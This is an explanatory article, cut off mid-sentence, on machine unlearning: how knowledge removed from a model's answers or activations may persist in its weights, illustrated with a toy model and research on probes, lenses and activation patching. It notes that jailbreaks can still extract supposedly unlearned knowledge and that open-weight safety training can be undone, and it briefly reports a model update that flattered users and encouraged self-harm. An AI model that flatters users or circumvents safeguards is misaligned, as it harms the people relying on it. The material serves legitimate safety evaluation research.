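# Knowledge in a model's activations and knowledge in its weights

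## What weights and activations are, and why a fact can be in one and not the other

A language model is a program that continues text, and it stores everything it has learned as numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes from its weights and a particular input, so they change with the input. The distinction matters to researchers who try to delete knowledge from a trained model, such as private details or how to build weapons. They have found that a fact can disappear from a model's answers, and sometimes from its activations too, while someone can still recover it from the weights.

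### From weights to activations

A language model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple arithmetic units with connections from each layer to the next. Each connection has a weight, a number that multiplies the input to that connection. If the weight is 2, an input of 3 becomes 6 and an input of 5 becomes 10, but the weight stays 2. Each unit adds up many such products and applies a fixed function to the sum. A large model has billions of weights.

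A forward pass is one run of an input through all the layers. The text enters as lists of numbers, each layer computes new lists from the previous layer's, and the last layer gives a score to every word or word fragment that could come next. The program picks one, appends it to the text and starts another forward pass. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* describes activations as representing features of the input, and weights as computing later features from earlier ones.

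Training produces the weights. An algorithm compares the model's outputs with examples, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Fine-tuning is a further, usually much shorter, round of training on additional data. It changes the weights, whereas a prompt changes only the activations. Researchers also understand activations better than weights. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write that earlier work found substantial structure in the activations but made little progress on the weights. That helps explain why people so often check the activations to see whether a fact is gone.

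### Unlearning, and what changes when the weights are public

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. The aim is to remove the influence of one set of data, called the forget set, while preserving the influence of another, called the retain set. Some methods run training in reverse on the forget set, so that the model gets worse at predicting it. Others train the model to refuse questions about the forbidden subject, or scramble its activations whenever the subject comes up. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, object to calling all of these methods "unlearning". They would reserve the word for removing the influence of a precisely specified forget set, and would call most of the other methods suppression, editing or refusal. They object partly because a benchmark that counts only how often a model fails to give the forgotten answer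 will give a high score to a model that still has the knowledge but has stopped giving the answer.

This worry predates the current generation of language models. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) imagined a request to remove the digit 9 from a program that reads handwritten digits. The operators delete 9 from the list of possible outputs, so the program labels every picture of a 9 as a random digit from 0 to 8. They asked whether that was enough, since perhaps the system still contains the information and "just suppresses it in the output".

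Suppression may be enough for a model that people can reach only through a company's website, because the company can filter both what users send and what they receive. But anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that users can fine-tune such a model for harmful purposes or undo its safety training, and that nobody can recall the weights once they are released. External filters don't help, because whoever runs the model can switch them off.

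Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate the difference with two OpenAI releases. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to an earlier version. It could not do the same for users of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month when the paper was written. As Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, one person can also modify an open-weight model and pass the result on to many others without the developer seeing it. The stakes rise as models become more capable, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind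 the most advanced proprietary ones.

A developer who is about to publish a model's weights needs to know both how the model answers and what somebody else could do with the weights.

### A model small enough to read

A toy model stores the birth years of 100 invented people. Each year is one of four equally likely options, say 1950, 1960, 1970 or 1980. Two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the year, so each birth year is 2 bits of information and all 100 are 200 bits.

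The model stores the years in a table of weights, *T*, with one row for each person and one column for each of the four possible birth years. Each row has a 1 under the correct year and 0 under the other three. To ask about person 17, a user feeds in a list *x* of 100 numbers, all 0 except for a 1 in position 17. Multiplying *x* by *T* picks out row 17, which gives a score for each year. If that person was born in 1970, the scores are (0, 0, 1, 0). The model outputs the year with the highest score, or nothing if all four scores are equal.

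One more weight, *g*, acts as a gate. The model multiplies by *g* at some point between the name and the answer. When *g* = 1, the gate has no effect and the model answers correctly for all 100 people. Suppose a developer wants the model to forget the birth years. The 100 records are the forget set, and the table could be a small part of a larger network that should retain its other knowledge.

If the gate comes after the table and *g* is 0, the model looks up row 17, gets (0, 0, 1, 0), multiplies it by zero and outputs nothing. Anyone who inspects the activation just before the gate can still read 1970 from it. The "Hiding" method that Golatkar and colleagues used as a comparison works this way on image classifiers. It deletes the row of final-layer weights that produces the score for the unwanted class and leaves the earlier layers unchanged.

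After unlearning, a language model's activations can still contain a fact that the model no longer gives in its answers. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) asked an unlearned model in which year, according to Elton John, Paul O'Grady had hosted a stag party for him and David Furnish. The model answered 2004. They had also trained a small decoder to read answers from the activations, and when they attached it at layer 28, three layers before the end, it gave the correct year, 2005. This one answer could be luck, since a decoder trained on news stories will sometimes produce the right year by chance. Stronger evidence comes from three standard benchmarks, where they recovered substantial parts of the supposedly forgotten material from activations, even where the outputs indicated that unlearning had succeeded.

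If we next place the gate before the table and again set *g* to 0, the model multiplies the name by zero first, so the table receives a list of 100 zeros and outputs (0, 0, 0, 0). Every activation after the name is zero for every person, so no instrument for reading activations could find a birth year there. The table is still intact, and anyone who has the weights can read row 17 or set *g* back to 1 and get all 100 answers again. Restoring *g* means setting it to the same number whatever the birth years are, so the 200 bits cannot have come from that change and must already have been in the table.

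The two models have the same 401 weights. One computes *g*(*xT*) and the other computes (*gx*)*T*. These are equal for every name and every value of *g*, so a user who can only ask questions can't tell the models apart. They differ only in the order of two multiplications, which determines whether the year can be read from the activations.

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) is a rough counterpart in real language models. It perturbs the activations in some of the layers when a prompt touches on the forbidden subject. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, observe that probes (small predictors trained to read a property from activations) do poorly on RMU models, although jailbreaks (prompts built to defeat a safeguard) can still extract the information. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) similarly reports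 that after unlearning with RMU or with NPO, another common method, an internal readout drops to the level of items that the model never knew. The paper classifies both methods as erasure because prompts do not bring the answers back, but it acknowledges that light fine-tuning can restore some of them.

The two papers disagree about what prompts can do to an RMU model. The word "erasure" is a larger problem, because the toy model with its gate before the table would also pass a test for erasure done without changing the weights, even though nothing has been erased from it.

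A gate can be separate from the model. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that scores each input and redirects the activations if the score passes a threshold. Otherwise, it leaves the computation alone. The method involves no training and no access to the weights, so it takes little compute, and it barely harms the model's other abilities. The weights still hold exactly what they held before, and anyone who has downloaded them can run the model without the gate.

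Finally, suppose the developer overwrites each person's row in the table with one of the four years, drawn at random without consulting the old entry. With *g* = 1, the model still answers every question fluently, but it is right only about 25% of the time, by chance. Both the table and the activations now contain the random year. The true birth years can't be recovered from the model, whatever the value of the gate, because none of the 401 weights depends on them any longer.

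| State of the toy model | Output | Activations after the name | Birth-year information in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, *g* = 1 | Correct for all 100 people | Show the year | 200 bits |
| Gate after the table, *g* = 0 | None | Show the year before the gate | 200 bits |
| Gate before the table, *g* = 0 | None | All zero | 200 bits |
| Table overwritten at random, *g* = 1 | Correct for about 25 people, by luck | Show a random year | None |

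The columns correspond to three separate questions about any fact and any model: whether the model outputs the fact, whether its activations show it, and whether its weights hold it. Much confusion in the literature comes from using evidence about one question to answer another. Deeb and Roger call knowledge hidden if the model no longer expresses it but someone could still recover it from the weights, and removed if nobody could. In the toy model, both positions of the gate hide the birth years, and only overwriting removes them.

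The third question is hard because the rows of real weights are not labelled. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks small enough that they could read the weights directly. Each network learned to detect several combinations of inputs, and each combination left a recognisable pattern in the first layer. The researchers then ran training in reverse on one combination, with settings chosen so that the network stopped detecting it entirely but still detected the others. The pattern for the "forgotten" combination barely changed direction. Its cosine distance from the original, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated, was 0.000 in the neurons that detect combinations and 0.002 in those that suppress false alarms. These figures show that the pattern survived, although the weights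 may have shrunk uniformly, which cosine distance does not measure.

Kodama and colleagues also trained a second network to imitate the first, using only data without the target combination. The distances for this second network were about 1. A separately trained network might store the same combination in other neurons, so a large distance is only weak evidence that the combination is missing. The absence of the combination from the second network's training data is better evidence.

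### What true absence looks like

The usual standard for unlearning is a reference model, which, like that second network, is trained in the same way as the original but without the forget set. If unlearning has worked, the unlearned model should be indistinguishable from the reference model. Developers could get a perfect result by releasing the reference model itself, but *The Unseen Threat* (2026) notes that retraining for every request is often too expensive to be practical. Researchers therefore use reference models mainly for comparison, in experiments small enough to make training one practical.

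A model without the knowledge would still get some answers right. A toy model that had never met the 100 people would guess about 25 birth years correctly. If a developer moves every entry in the table one column to the right, with the last column wrapping round to the first, the model gets all 100 people wrong. That is worse than guessing, yet the table still holds all 200 bits for anyone who works out the shift. Golatkar and colleagues found that image classifiers can also fail without having lost the knowledge. When they retrained networks without 100 images of one class, the networks misclassified only 15.3% of those images in a set of celebrity faces and 19.3% in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, because they had learned the class from its other images. Hiding the class raised the error to 100%, which is further from the reference model's error and no closer to forgetting.

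The standard is limited because it concerns data, and a developer may care about facts. If a birth year also appears in the retain set, the reference model will learn it from there, and an unlearned model that matches the reference perfectly will still contain it. Invented facts avoid this problem. Deeb and Roger built one of their test sets from randomly generated names and birth years, much like the toy model's table, so that they could be confident that no fact could be guessed from the others. They fine-tuned their models on this set before trying to unlearn it.

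Comparing outputs is also not enough to tell whether a network has forgotten something. When Golatkar and colleagues tried to make a network forget an entire class, they compared a reference model that had never seen the class with a network that had the class hidden. Both misclassified every image of that class, and their error rates on the general test set were nearly the same (18.4% and 18.2% on the faces, 21.1% and 21.0% on CIFAR-10). By these measures, hiding the class was almost equivalent to never having seen it, even though it removed only one row from the last layer. Golatkar and colleagues therefore defined forgetting in terms of the weights, and required that no function of them reveal what the model had learned from the forget set.

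## Presence in the activations: what a readout can and cannot show

Golatkar and colleagues defined forgetting in terms of a model's weights, but nobody can yet look up a fact in the weights of a large language model. Most internal tests of unlearning therefore use the activations. They apply a readout, which is any procedure that turns activations into a guess at the fact. These tests can establish activation-level presence, which means that a specified kind of readout can obtain the fact from the activations on ordinary inputs. Ordinary inputs are a specified set of normal questions, without prompts designed to bypass safeguards.

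### What the claim depends on

We can judge whether such a claim is true only after choosing the inputs, the layer and token, the class of readouts, and the baseline that a readout must beat. We have to specify both layer and token because a model computes a separate list of activations at every layer for every token (a word or word fragment). Changing any of these choices can change whether the claim is true, as variants of the toy model with 100 birth years show.

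Suppose the gate before the table closes only when a question contains the word "born". Then "When was person 17 born?" leaves only zeros after the name, while "How old is person 17?" puts the year in the activations. A tester who asks only the first kind of question will report that the year is absent. The restriction to ordinary inputs also prevents the opposite error, because a prompt that mentions "person 17, born in 1970" puts the year into the activations of any model, including one that never learned it.

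Where the readout is taken matters just as much. If the gate comes after the table, the year can be read from the activations before the gate but is gone after it. The year is also missing at every token before the name, because the model processes text from left to right and cannot look up a person before their name appears.

If a readout names the right birth year for 40 of the 100 people, when guessing would get 25, the difference could come from leftover knowledge. If the invented people have realistic first names, it could also come from the names alone, because first names go in and out of fashion. The baseline should therefore be the same kind of readout applied to the reference model, which never saw the birth years. If that readout also gets 40, the score is not evidence that the unlearned model kept any knowledge of the birth years.

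### Usable information

Whether a probe can read a fact from the activations can depend on the class of readouts allowed. Suppose that one layer encodes whether a person was born before 1970 in two numbers, *a* and *b*, each of which is +1 or −1. The two numbers are equal for people born before 1970 and different for everyone else, and each of the four combinations belongs to 25 people. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability. Its best option here is to give everyone a 50% chance, because *a* is +1 for half of the older people and half of the younger ones, and so is *b*. A probe that can multiply *a* by *b* gets all 100 people right from the same activations.

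Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made the allowed readouts part of the definition of information. Let *Y* be the fact, *X* the activations, and V the set of predictors that an observer may use, each of which assigns a probability to every possible answer. A predictor's surprise is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right answer. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in V can reach when it sees *X*, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without seeing *X*. The usable information is the difference:

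I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

The definition requires that predictors in V be free to ignore *X*, which keeps the difference from falling below zero.

In the example, half of the people were born before 1970, so the best prediction without the activations is 50%, and H_V(Y) is −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit. If V contains only linear predictors, *a* and *b* do not improve the prediction, so H_V(Y|X) is still 1 bit and the usable information is 0. If V also contains predictors that multiply, H_V(Y|X) falls to 0 and the usable information is 1 bit. If the model's next layer computes the product *ab* and passes on only that, a linear predictor can read the answer from it, so the linearly usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit.

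Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure, is the special case in which V contains every possible predictor. It is 1 bit at both layers, and no processing can raise it. An unlimited predictor can compute the product from *a* and *b* itself, so it gains nothing when the next layer does so. A limited predictor cannot compute the product, so it gains when the model does. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted encrypted messages. Someone with unlimited computing power can learn as much from them as from the plain text, but an ordinary reader can learn almost nothing until someone decrypts them.

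In principle, a larger V never raises the surprise. In practice, complex predictors need more data, and Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that loosens as V grows more complex. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) use the idea to compare networks, and conclude that representations that look different to a rigid observer can look identical to a more flexible one.

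Together, the earlier choices define a test for presence. A set of facts is present at a given layer and token, for given inputs and readouts, if the usable information there exceeds the baseline, which is preferably the same quantity measured in the reference model. Because the result is an average over many facts, one correct reading is weak evidence. Measuring in bits also shows how much information a given accuracy represents. Suppose the readout that got 40 people right gives its first choice of year a probability of 40% and each other year 20%, and its first choice is right 40% of the time. It cuts the average surprise from 2 bits a person to about 1.92, so it has obtained only about 8 of the 200 bits.

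### Probes and lenses

To train a linear probe, researchers run the model on many questions whose answers they know, record the activations at one place in the model, and fit weights that predict the answers from those activations. They score the probe on examples held back from the fitting. The model's own weights do not change. Researchers can train a probe for any property they can label, but each probe detects only the property they trained it for.

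Lenses need no labels, because they use the model's own vocabulary. At each token, a language model keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, the model multiplies this list by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for every token that could come next. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, applies the same multiplication to the list at an earlier layer. In the largest version of GPT-2, this turns 1,600 numbers into scores for 50,257 tokens. Early layers sometimes gave nonsense, later layers gave words of the right general kind, and the guesses then got closer to the final output.

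The logit lens works because each layer tends to make a small change to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers use similar coordinates. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could rotate its activations at every layer without losing information or changing its computation, and the lens would then produce gibberish. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails on some real models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The paper's tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, trained so that the readout matches the model's final output.

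The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, derives its correction from cause and effect. A small nudge to the activations at one layer changes the last layer's activations at that token and at later ones, roughly in proportion to the nudge. The Jacobian is the matrix of those proportions. Averaging it over a thousand prompts, and over all pairs of earlier and later tokens, gives one matrix *J* for each layer. The readout of an activation *h* is then

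lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*Jh*))

where *W* is the unembedding, norm rescales the numbers as the model itself does, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. If *J* leaves its input unchanged, this is the logit lens. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends, on average, to make the model say now or later.

In one demonstration, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the sentence, the lens showed "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones, although neither word appeared in the output. Gurnee and colleagues say the tuned lens is less suited to finding such intermediate steps because it is trained to match the output, which makes it skip ahead to the next word.

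The Jacobian lens also misses some of the information in the activations. It names only concepts that have a single token of their own, and its readouts are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. The readouts also depend on the task. The word "past" appeared in the readouts for a passage if the model had to say when the passage was set, but never if it only had to continue the passage. The continuation was still in the past tense, so the model was using information that the lens did not show.

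### Activation patching and the Unlearning Depth Score

Activation patching copies activations from one run into another and measures how the result changes. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) uses this method in a test of unlearning called the Unlearning Depth Score. The test uses three models: a reference model, the unlearned model and the full model, which was trained on all the data. The full model serves as the decoder because it has learned the facts and its later layers can turn activations into answers.

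The first stage finds the layers where the knowledge makes a difference. The testers feed the full model a question with its correct answer and record the log-probability it gives each token of the answer's key phrase. They then run the reference model on the same text and copy its activations at one layer into the full model, at the tokens from which it predicts the phrase. The average log-probability falls by *d*₁. If *d*₁ is large, the full model's activations at that layer contain something the reference model's activations lack. The testers repeat this for every layer and keep those where *d*₁ is above 0.05.

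The second stage does the same with the unlearned model's activations, giving a drop *d*₂. If the knowledge is gone from that layer, *d*₂ should be about as large as *d*₁. If it is intact, the full model can still finish the answer from the copied activations, and *d*₂ is close to 0. The ratio *r* = *d*₂/*d*₁, cut off below 0 and above 1, is the share of the knowledge erased at that layer. The score for one fact is the average of *r* over the layers that were kept, weighted by *d*₁:

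UDS = Σ *d*₁*r* / Σ *d*₁

A fact scores 0 if it is intact and 1 if it has been erased to the level of the reference model. A model's score is the average over all its facts.

With a blank table as the reference, the formula gives the toy model a different score for each position of the gate. If the gate comes after the table, the activations just before the gate still carry the year and those just after it do not, so *r* is 0 and 1 respectively, and the score is 0.5. If the gate comes before the table, every activation after the name is zero, as in the reference model, and the score is a perfect 1. The score therefore distinguishes two models that no user could tell apart by asking questions, but it cannot distinguish the model with the gate before the table, whose weights still hold 200 bits, from a model whose table is blank.

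Lee and colleagues tested the score on small Llama models with a benchmark of questions about invented authors. The score rose, as it should, when more of the forget set was left out of training. In the smallest model, which has about a billion weights, it was 0.153 with 10% left out, 0.496 with 50% and 1.000 with 100%. The last score is 1 by construction because that model is the reference. To test faithfulness, they measured how well the score separated 30 models trained on the forget set from 30 trained without it. The result was 0.971, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A threshold of 0.77 separated the two groups best.

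They tested the robustness of each measure on a pool of 150 unlearned models made with eight methods. For each measure, they included only models that kept at least 80% of the full model's general ability and counted as unlearned by that measure. They compressed the models' weights to 4 bits each and, separately, retrained the models for one pass on the forget set. A measure does well if compression barely changes its value and retraining changes it about as much as it does for the reference model.

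| Measure | Faithfulness | Stability under compression | Stability under retraining | Combined robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 | 0.932 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 | 0.879 |
| Truth Ratio (based on outputs) | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 | 0.379 |
| CKA (compares the geometry of activations) | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 | 0.026 |

Based on these figures, Lee and colleagues suggest that testers could use the score to skip much of the resource-intensive checking after compression and retraining. That assumes no unlearning method works like the gate before the table, where the score is perfect even though changing one number fully recovers the knowledge. The figures do support the narrower use of ranking models by what their activations still carry. This works even without a reference model. The second stage alone put the 150 models in nearly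 the same order (a rank correlation of 0.994), though it gives no fixed point that means "erased".

The score also varies with the inputs. In one model trained to answer "I don't know", it averaged 0.624 on yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 on every other type, such as questions about people's names and book titles. Testing only yes-or-no questions would have made the forgetting look much deeper than it was.

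### From "the probe succeeds" to "the model has the knowledge"

When a probe reads a supposedly forgotten fact from a model's activations, this shows that the model still has the knowledge only if certain conditions hold. The probe must have got the answer from the activations rather than learned it during its own training, and the answer must not have been guessable from the question. If "having" knowledge means being able to act on it, the model must also use what the probe found.

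Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed that the first premise can fail badly. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. They also built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word has which tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The second probe's success on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because it does almost as well on random tags.

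Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the probe with a hidden layer. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised that probe's selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy on the real task. Selectivity and accuracy can also rank layers differently. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0), perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first.

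The danger that a probe memorises its answers is greater for facts than for grammar. A birth year is an arbitrary label attached to a name, like a control tag. If the same people appear in the probe's training and test data, it can memorise their real years as easily as invented ones. Testing the probe only on people who were not in its training data prevents this. It then cannot predict random years, and any success with real years has to come from the model or from hints in the names. This test is harder to pass, because the probe can succeed only if the model represents years in a similar way for different people.

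Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how much effort a probe needs as well as how well it ends up doing. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first block uncompressed. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block, and so on with growing blocks. With *K* possible labels and a first block of *t* examples, the total length is

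*L* = *t* log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*(next block)

where each *p* is the probability that the latest probe gives to the labels in the following block. If the activations display the property clearly, a few examples suffice to learn it and the message is short. If the probe has to memorise, it improves slowly and the message is long.

On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, a probe scored 93.7% on real parts of speech and 96.3% on the control task, which uses random tags. Accuracy alone would suggest that the layer encodes random tags better than grammar. Message length ranks the two correctly, at 173 kilobits for parts of speech and 302 for the control task. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on this layer favoured the control task in eight, and message length in none. Voita and Titov also replaced all of ELMo's weights above the lowest layer with random ones. A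 probe on the layer above still identified parts of speech with 95.7% accuracy, compared with 97.8% with the trained weights, although the message grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. A probe can therefore score highly even when little of its accuracy depends on what those upper weights learned.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticizes control tasks. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on one, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's standard, but the paper's other tests showed the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that activations cannot encode anything about random labels. Activations do encode which word is which, and a random tag depends only on the word, so a good score on the control task does not come from the probe alone.

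Researchers still use controls, but now design them around the specific shortcut a probe might take. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers of main interest scored higher than the control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as the baseline for interpreting a probe's accuracy.

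None of these controls deals with guessable answers. A probe may accurately report something that is in the activations only because the question implied it, as with the fashionable first names. Testers need the reference model to control for this. The first stage of the Unlearning Depth Score serves this purpose, and *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise corrects its audit for the rate at which a model that never saw the data produces apparent hits.

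The last premise concerns whether the model uses the information. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of a concept into the part that the Jacobian lens can express and the remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation. They then asked the model to think of, say, a sport. When they replaced the first part with the corresponding part for another sport, the new sport entered the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. A probe might well detect the concept in the remainder, even though the remainder has little influence on what the model reports.

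As with suppressed answers, information that the model fails to use may not matter while the weights stay private. But anyone who has downloaded the weights can read that information with their own probe. Some evidence also links leftover information to vulnerability to attacks more generally. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) compares the amount of residual knowledge in unlearned models' representations with the success of two attacks, and reports correlations between 0.45 and 0.71. These correlations are substantial, but they don't show whether the attacks exploit the same information that the audit measures.

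### From "the probe fails" to "the knowledge is absent"

A failed readout is harder to interpret, because the tester may simply have looked in the wrong way. The simplest mistake is to read the wrong layer. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that began by explaining what people sometimes mean by "plasma" and stopped just before the word was due again. The model correctly predicted "plasma", but the logit lens showed the word only in the very last layers. The model must have carried some trace of the word from its first appearance, in a form the lens could not read.

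The fact may also be there in a form too complicated for the probe, like the birth dates spread over *a* and *b*. In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) tried to reconstruct the input to each layer of an image-recognition network from its output, using linear decoders and then progressively wider nonlinear ones. Where a layer compressed its input into fewer numbers, the wider decoders kept recovering more, so the researchers treat any one decoder's result as a lower bound.

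Some researchers want the simplest possible probe, so that any success can be credited to the model rather than the probe. Others want the most powerful probe available, so that they don't underestimate the information in the activations. A claim that knowledge is present is most convincing when a simple probe finds it, and a claim that it is absent is most convincing when a powerful probe does not.

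A more powerful probe does not always give a better reading. *Refit the Probe* (2026) repeats one of its analyses with a nonlinear probe. In models trained one way, the scores rose slightly, from 0.961 to 0.969 in one case and from 0.804 to 0.852 in another. In models trained a different way, the score generally fell, for example from 0.560 to 0.525. If one class of predictors includes another, its best predictor is at least as good as the other's, but limited training may not find it.

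Unlearning can shift or rotate a model's activations without removing information from them, and a fixed readout then wrongly indicates that the information is gone. Lee and colleagues show this in a model trained to prefer answers such as "I don't know", using a question whose correct answer was "historical fiction". They computed an erasure score in the same way for two methods and got 0.801 with the logit lens and 0.209 with patching. At layer 13, the erased share was 100% by the logit lens but 23% by patching (*d*₁ was 1.299 and *d*₂ was 0.299), so the full model's later layers could still recover the answer from activations that the lens could not decode. At the last layer, where no further processing remains, the two methods agreed exactly.

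A readout refitted to the changed model can often follow such a shift. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, compared fixed and refitted probes while image models were training. They found that the information a refitted probe can recover may develop differently from the information a fixed probe can reach. A drop in a fixed readout after unlearning is therefore weak evidence of erasure until someone has refitted the readout or tried patching.

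*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* classed RMU and NPO as erasure. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, the settings of the two methods that did best on the usual benchmarks had depth scores of 0.667 and 0.619, both below the 0.77 threshold that best separated models without the knowledge from models with it. The two papers used different models and data, so their results do not strictly contradict each other. But the lower scores are a reason not to assume that either method generally erases knowledge just because one readout found none.

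A careful tester can address all of these problems by checking every layer, using strong probes, refitting the lenses and patching. The toy model whose gate comes before the table would still pass, even though its weights contain every birth year.

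## Presence in the weights as statistical dependence

To detect a birth year behind a closed gate, a test has to refer to the weights themselves. We can ask whether the weights would have been different if the year had been different, without knowing where or how the model stores the year. If so, the weights depend statistically on the year, and someone who knew enough about the training could in principle infer the year from the weights.

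### Mutual information

Mutual information measures in bits how strongly two uncertain quantities depend on each other. For a fact *Y* and weights *W*, it is

I(W; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|W)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the fact before seeing the weights, and H(Y|W) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has the weights and unlimited computing power. The difference is zero if the weights and the fact are independent, and it can't exceed H(Y), which is 2 bits for one of the toy model's birth years.

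Deeb and Roger use this quantity to define removal, and illustrate it with the founding year of the World Health Organization. The true year is 1948. Imagine another world where it is 1949 and every training document gives that year instead. A developer in each world trains a model and then applies the same unlearning procedure *U*. Training involves chance, such as the order of the examples, so two runs in the same world also give different weights. The procedure has removed the fact if chance is the only source of difference, so that nobody could predict from the world how the weights would differ. If θ stands for the weights after training and *Y* for the answer, *U* fully removes the fact if and only if

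I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Suppose both years in the example are equally likely, so H(Y) is 1 bit. After unlearning, the only trace is in the sign of one weight, which is positive in 75% of runs in the 1948 world and 25% of runs in the 1949 world. Someone who sees a positive sign can be 75% confident of 1948. The remaining uncertainty is −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 = 0.81 bits, so the mutual information is 0.19 bits. Even if the model failed every question about the WHO, its weights would not meet the criterion.

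Wrong answers can carry information too. Suppose the developer of the toy model overwrites each row of the table with a random *wrong* year, instead of one drawn from all four. The model now gives the wrong year for all 100 people, but each row rules out one of the four years. That leaves 2 − log₂ 3 = 0.42 bits per person, or about 42 of the original 200 bits. One of the unlearning methods that Deeb and Roger tested trains the model on every incorrect option of a multiple-choice question. If this worked perfectly, the model would give the wrong options equal probability and the right one none, so anyone could find the answer by picking the option with zero probability.

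### Matching a model that never saw the data

Golatkar and colleagues define forgetting by comparison with a reference model. They call any calculation on the weights a readout function. One readout runs the network on the forgotten images and records its confidence, and another counts how many rounds of retraining the network needs to relearn them. A scrubbing function *S* changes the weights after training, often by adding random noise. It succeeds against a readout *f* if the results have the same distribution as they would for a model trained only on the retained data:

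KL( P(f(S(w)) | D) ‖ P(f(S₀(w)) | Dᵣ) ) = 0

Here *D* is all the data, *Dᵣ* is the retain set, and *S₀* is some processing of the reference model's weights. KL divergence measures how easily someone could tell two distributions apart. It is the average of log(*p*/*q*) over outcomes drawn from the first distribution, where *p* and *q* are an outcome's probabilities under the first and second distributions. It is zero only if the distributions are identical. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

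*S₀* is needed because scrubbing may leave harmless marks. A table full of random years differs from a blank one, although neither reveals a true birth year. If *S₀* also fills the reference model's blank table with random years, the two match. *S₀* must not depend on the forget set. Otherwise the developer could leave the original weights unchanged and use *S₀* to retrain the reference model on all the data, and the two would match even though nothing had been removed.

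The definition also penalises a network for performing worse on the forgotten data than a network that never saw it. When Golatkar and colleagues retrained a network with random labels on the unwanted images, its uncertainty about most of them was close to that of pure guessing. A network that had never seen the images did not show this pattern, so trying to hide them this way could make them easier to detect.

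Nobody can test every readout, but two results make that unnecessary. A readout groups together all the weights that give the same result, and grouping can only make two distributions harder to tell apart. The KL divergence for any readout is therefore no larger than the divergence for the weights themselves. Golatkar and colleagues also prove that this divergence limits how much a readout can reveal about any attribute *Y* of the forget set. Together, the results give

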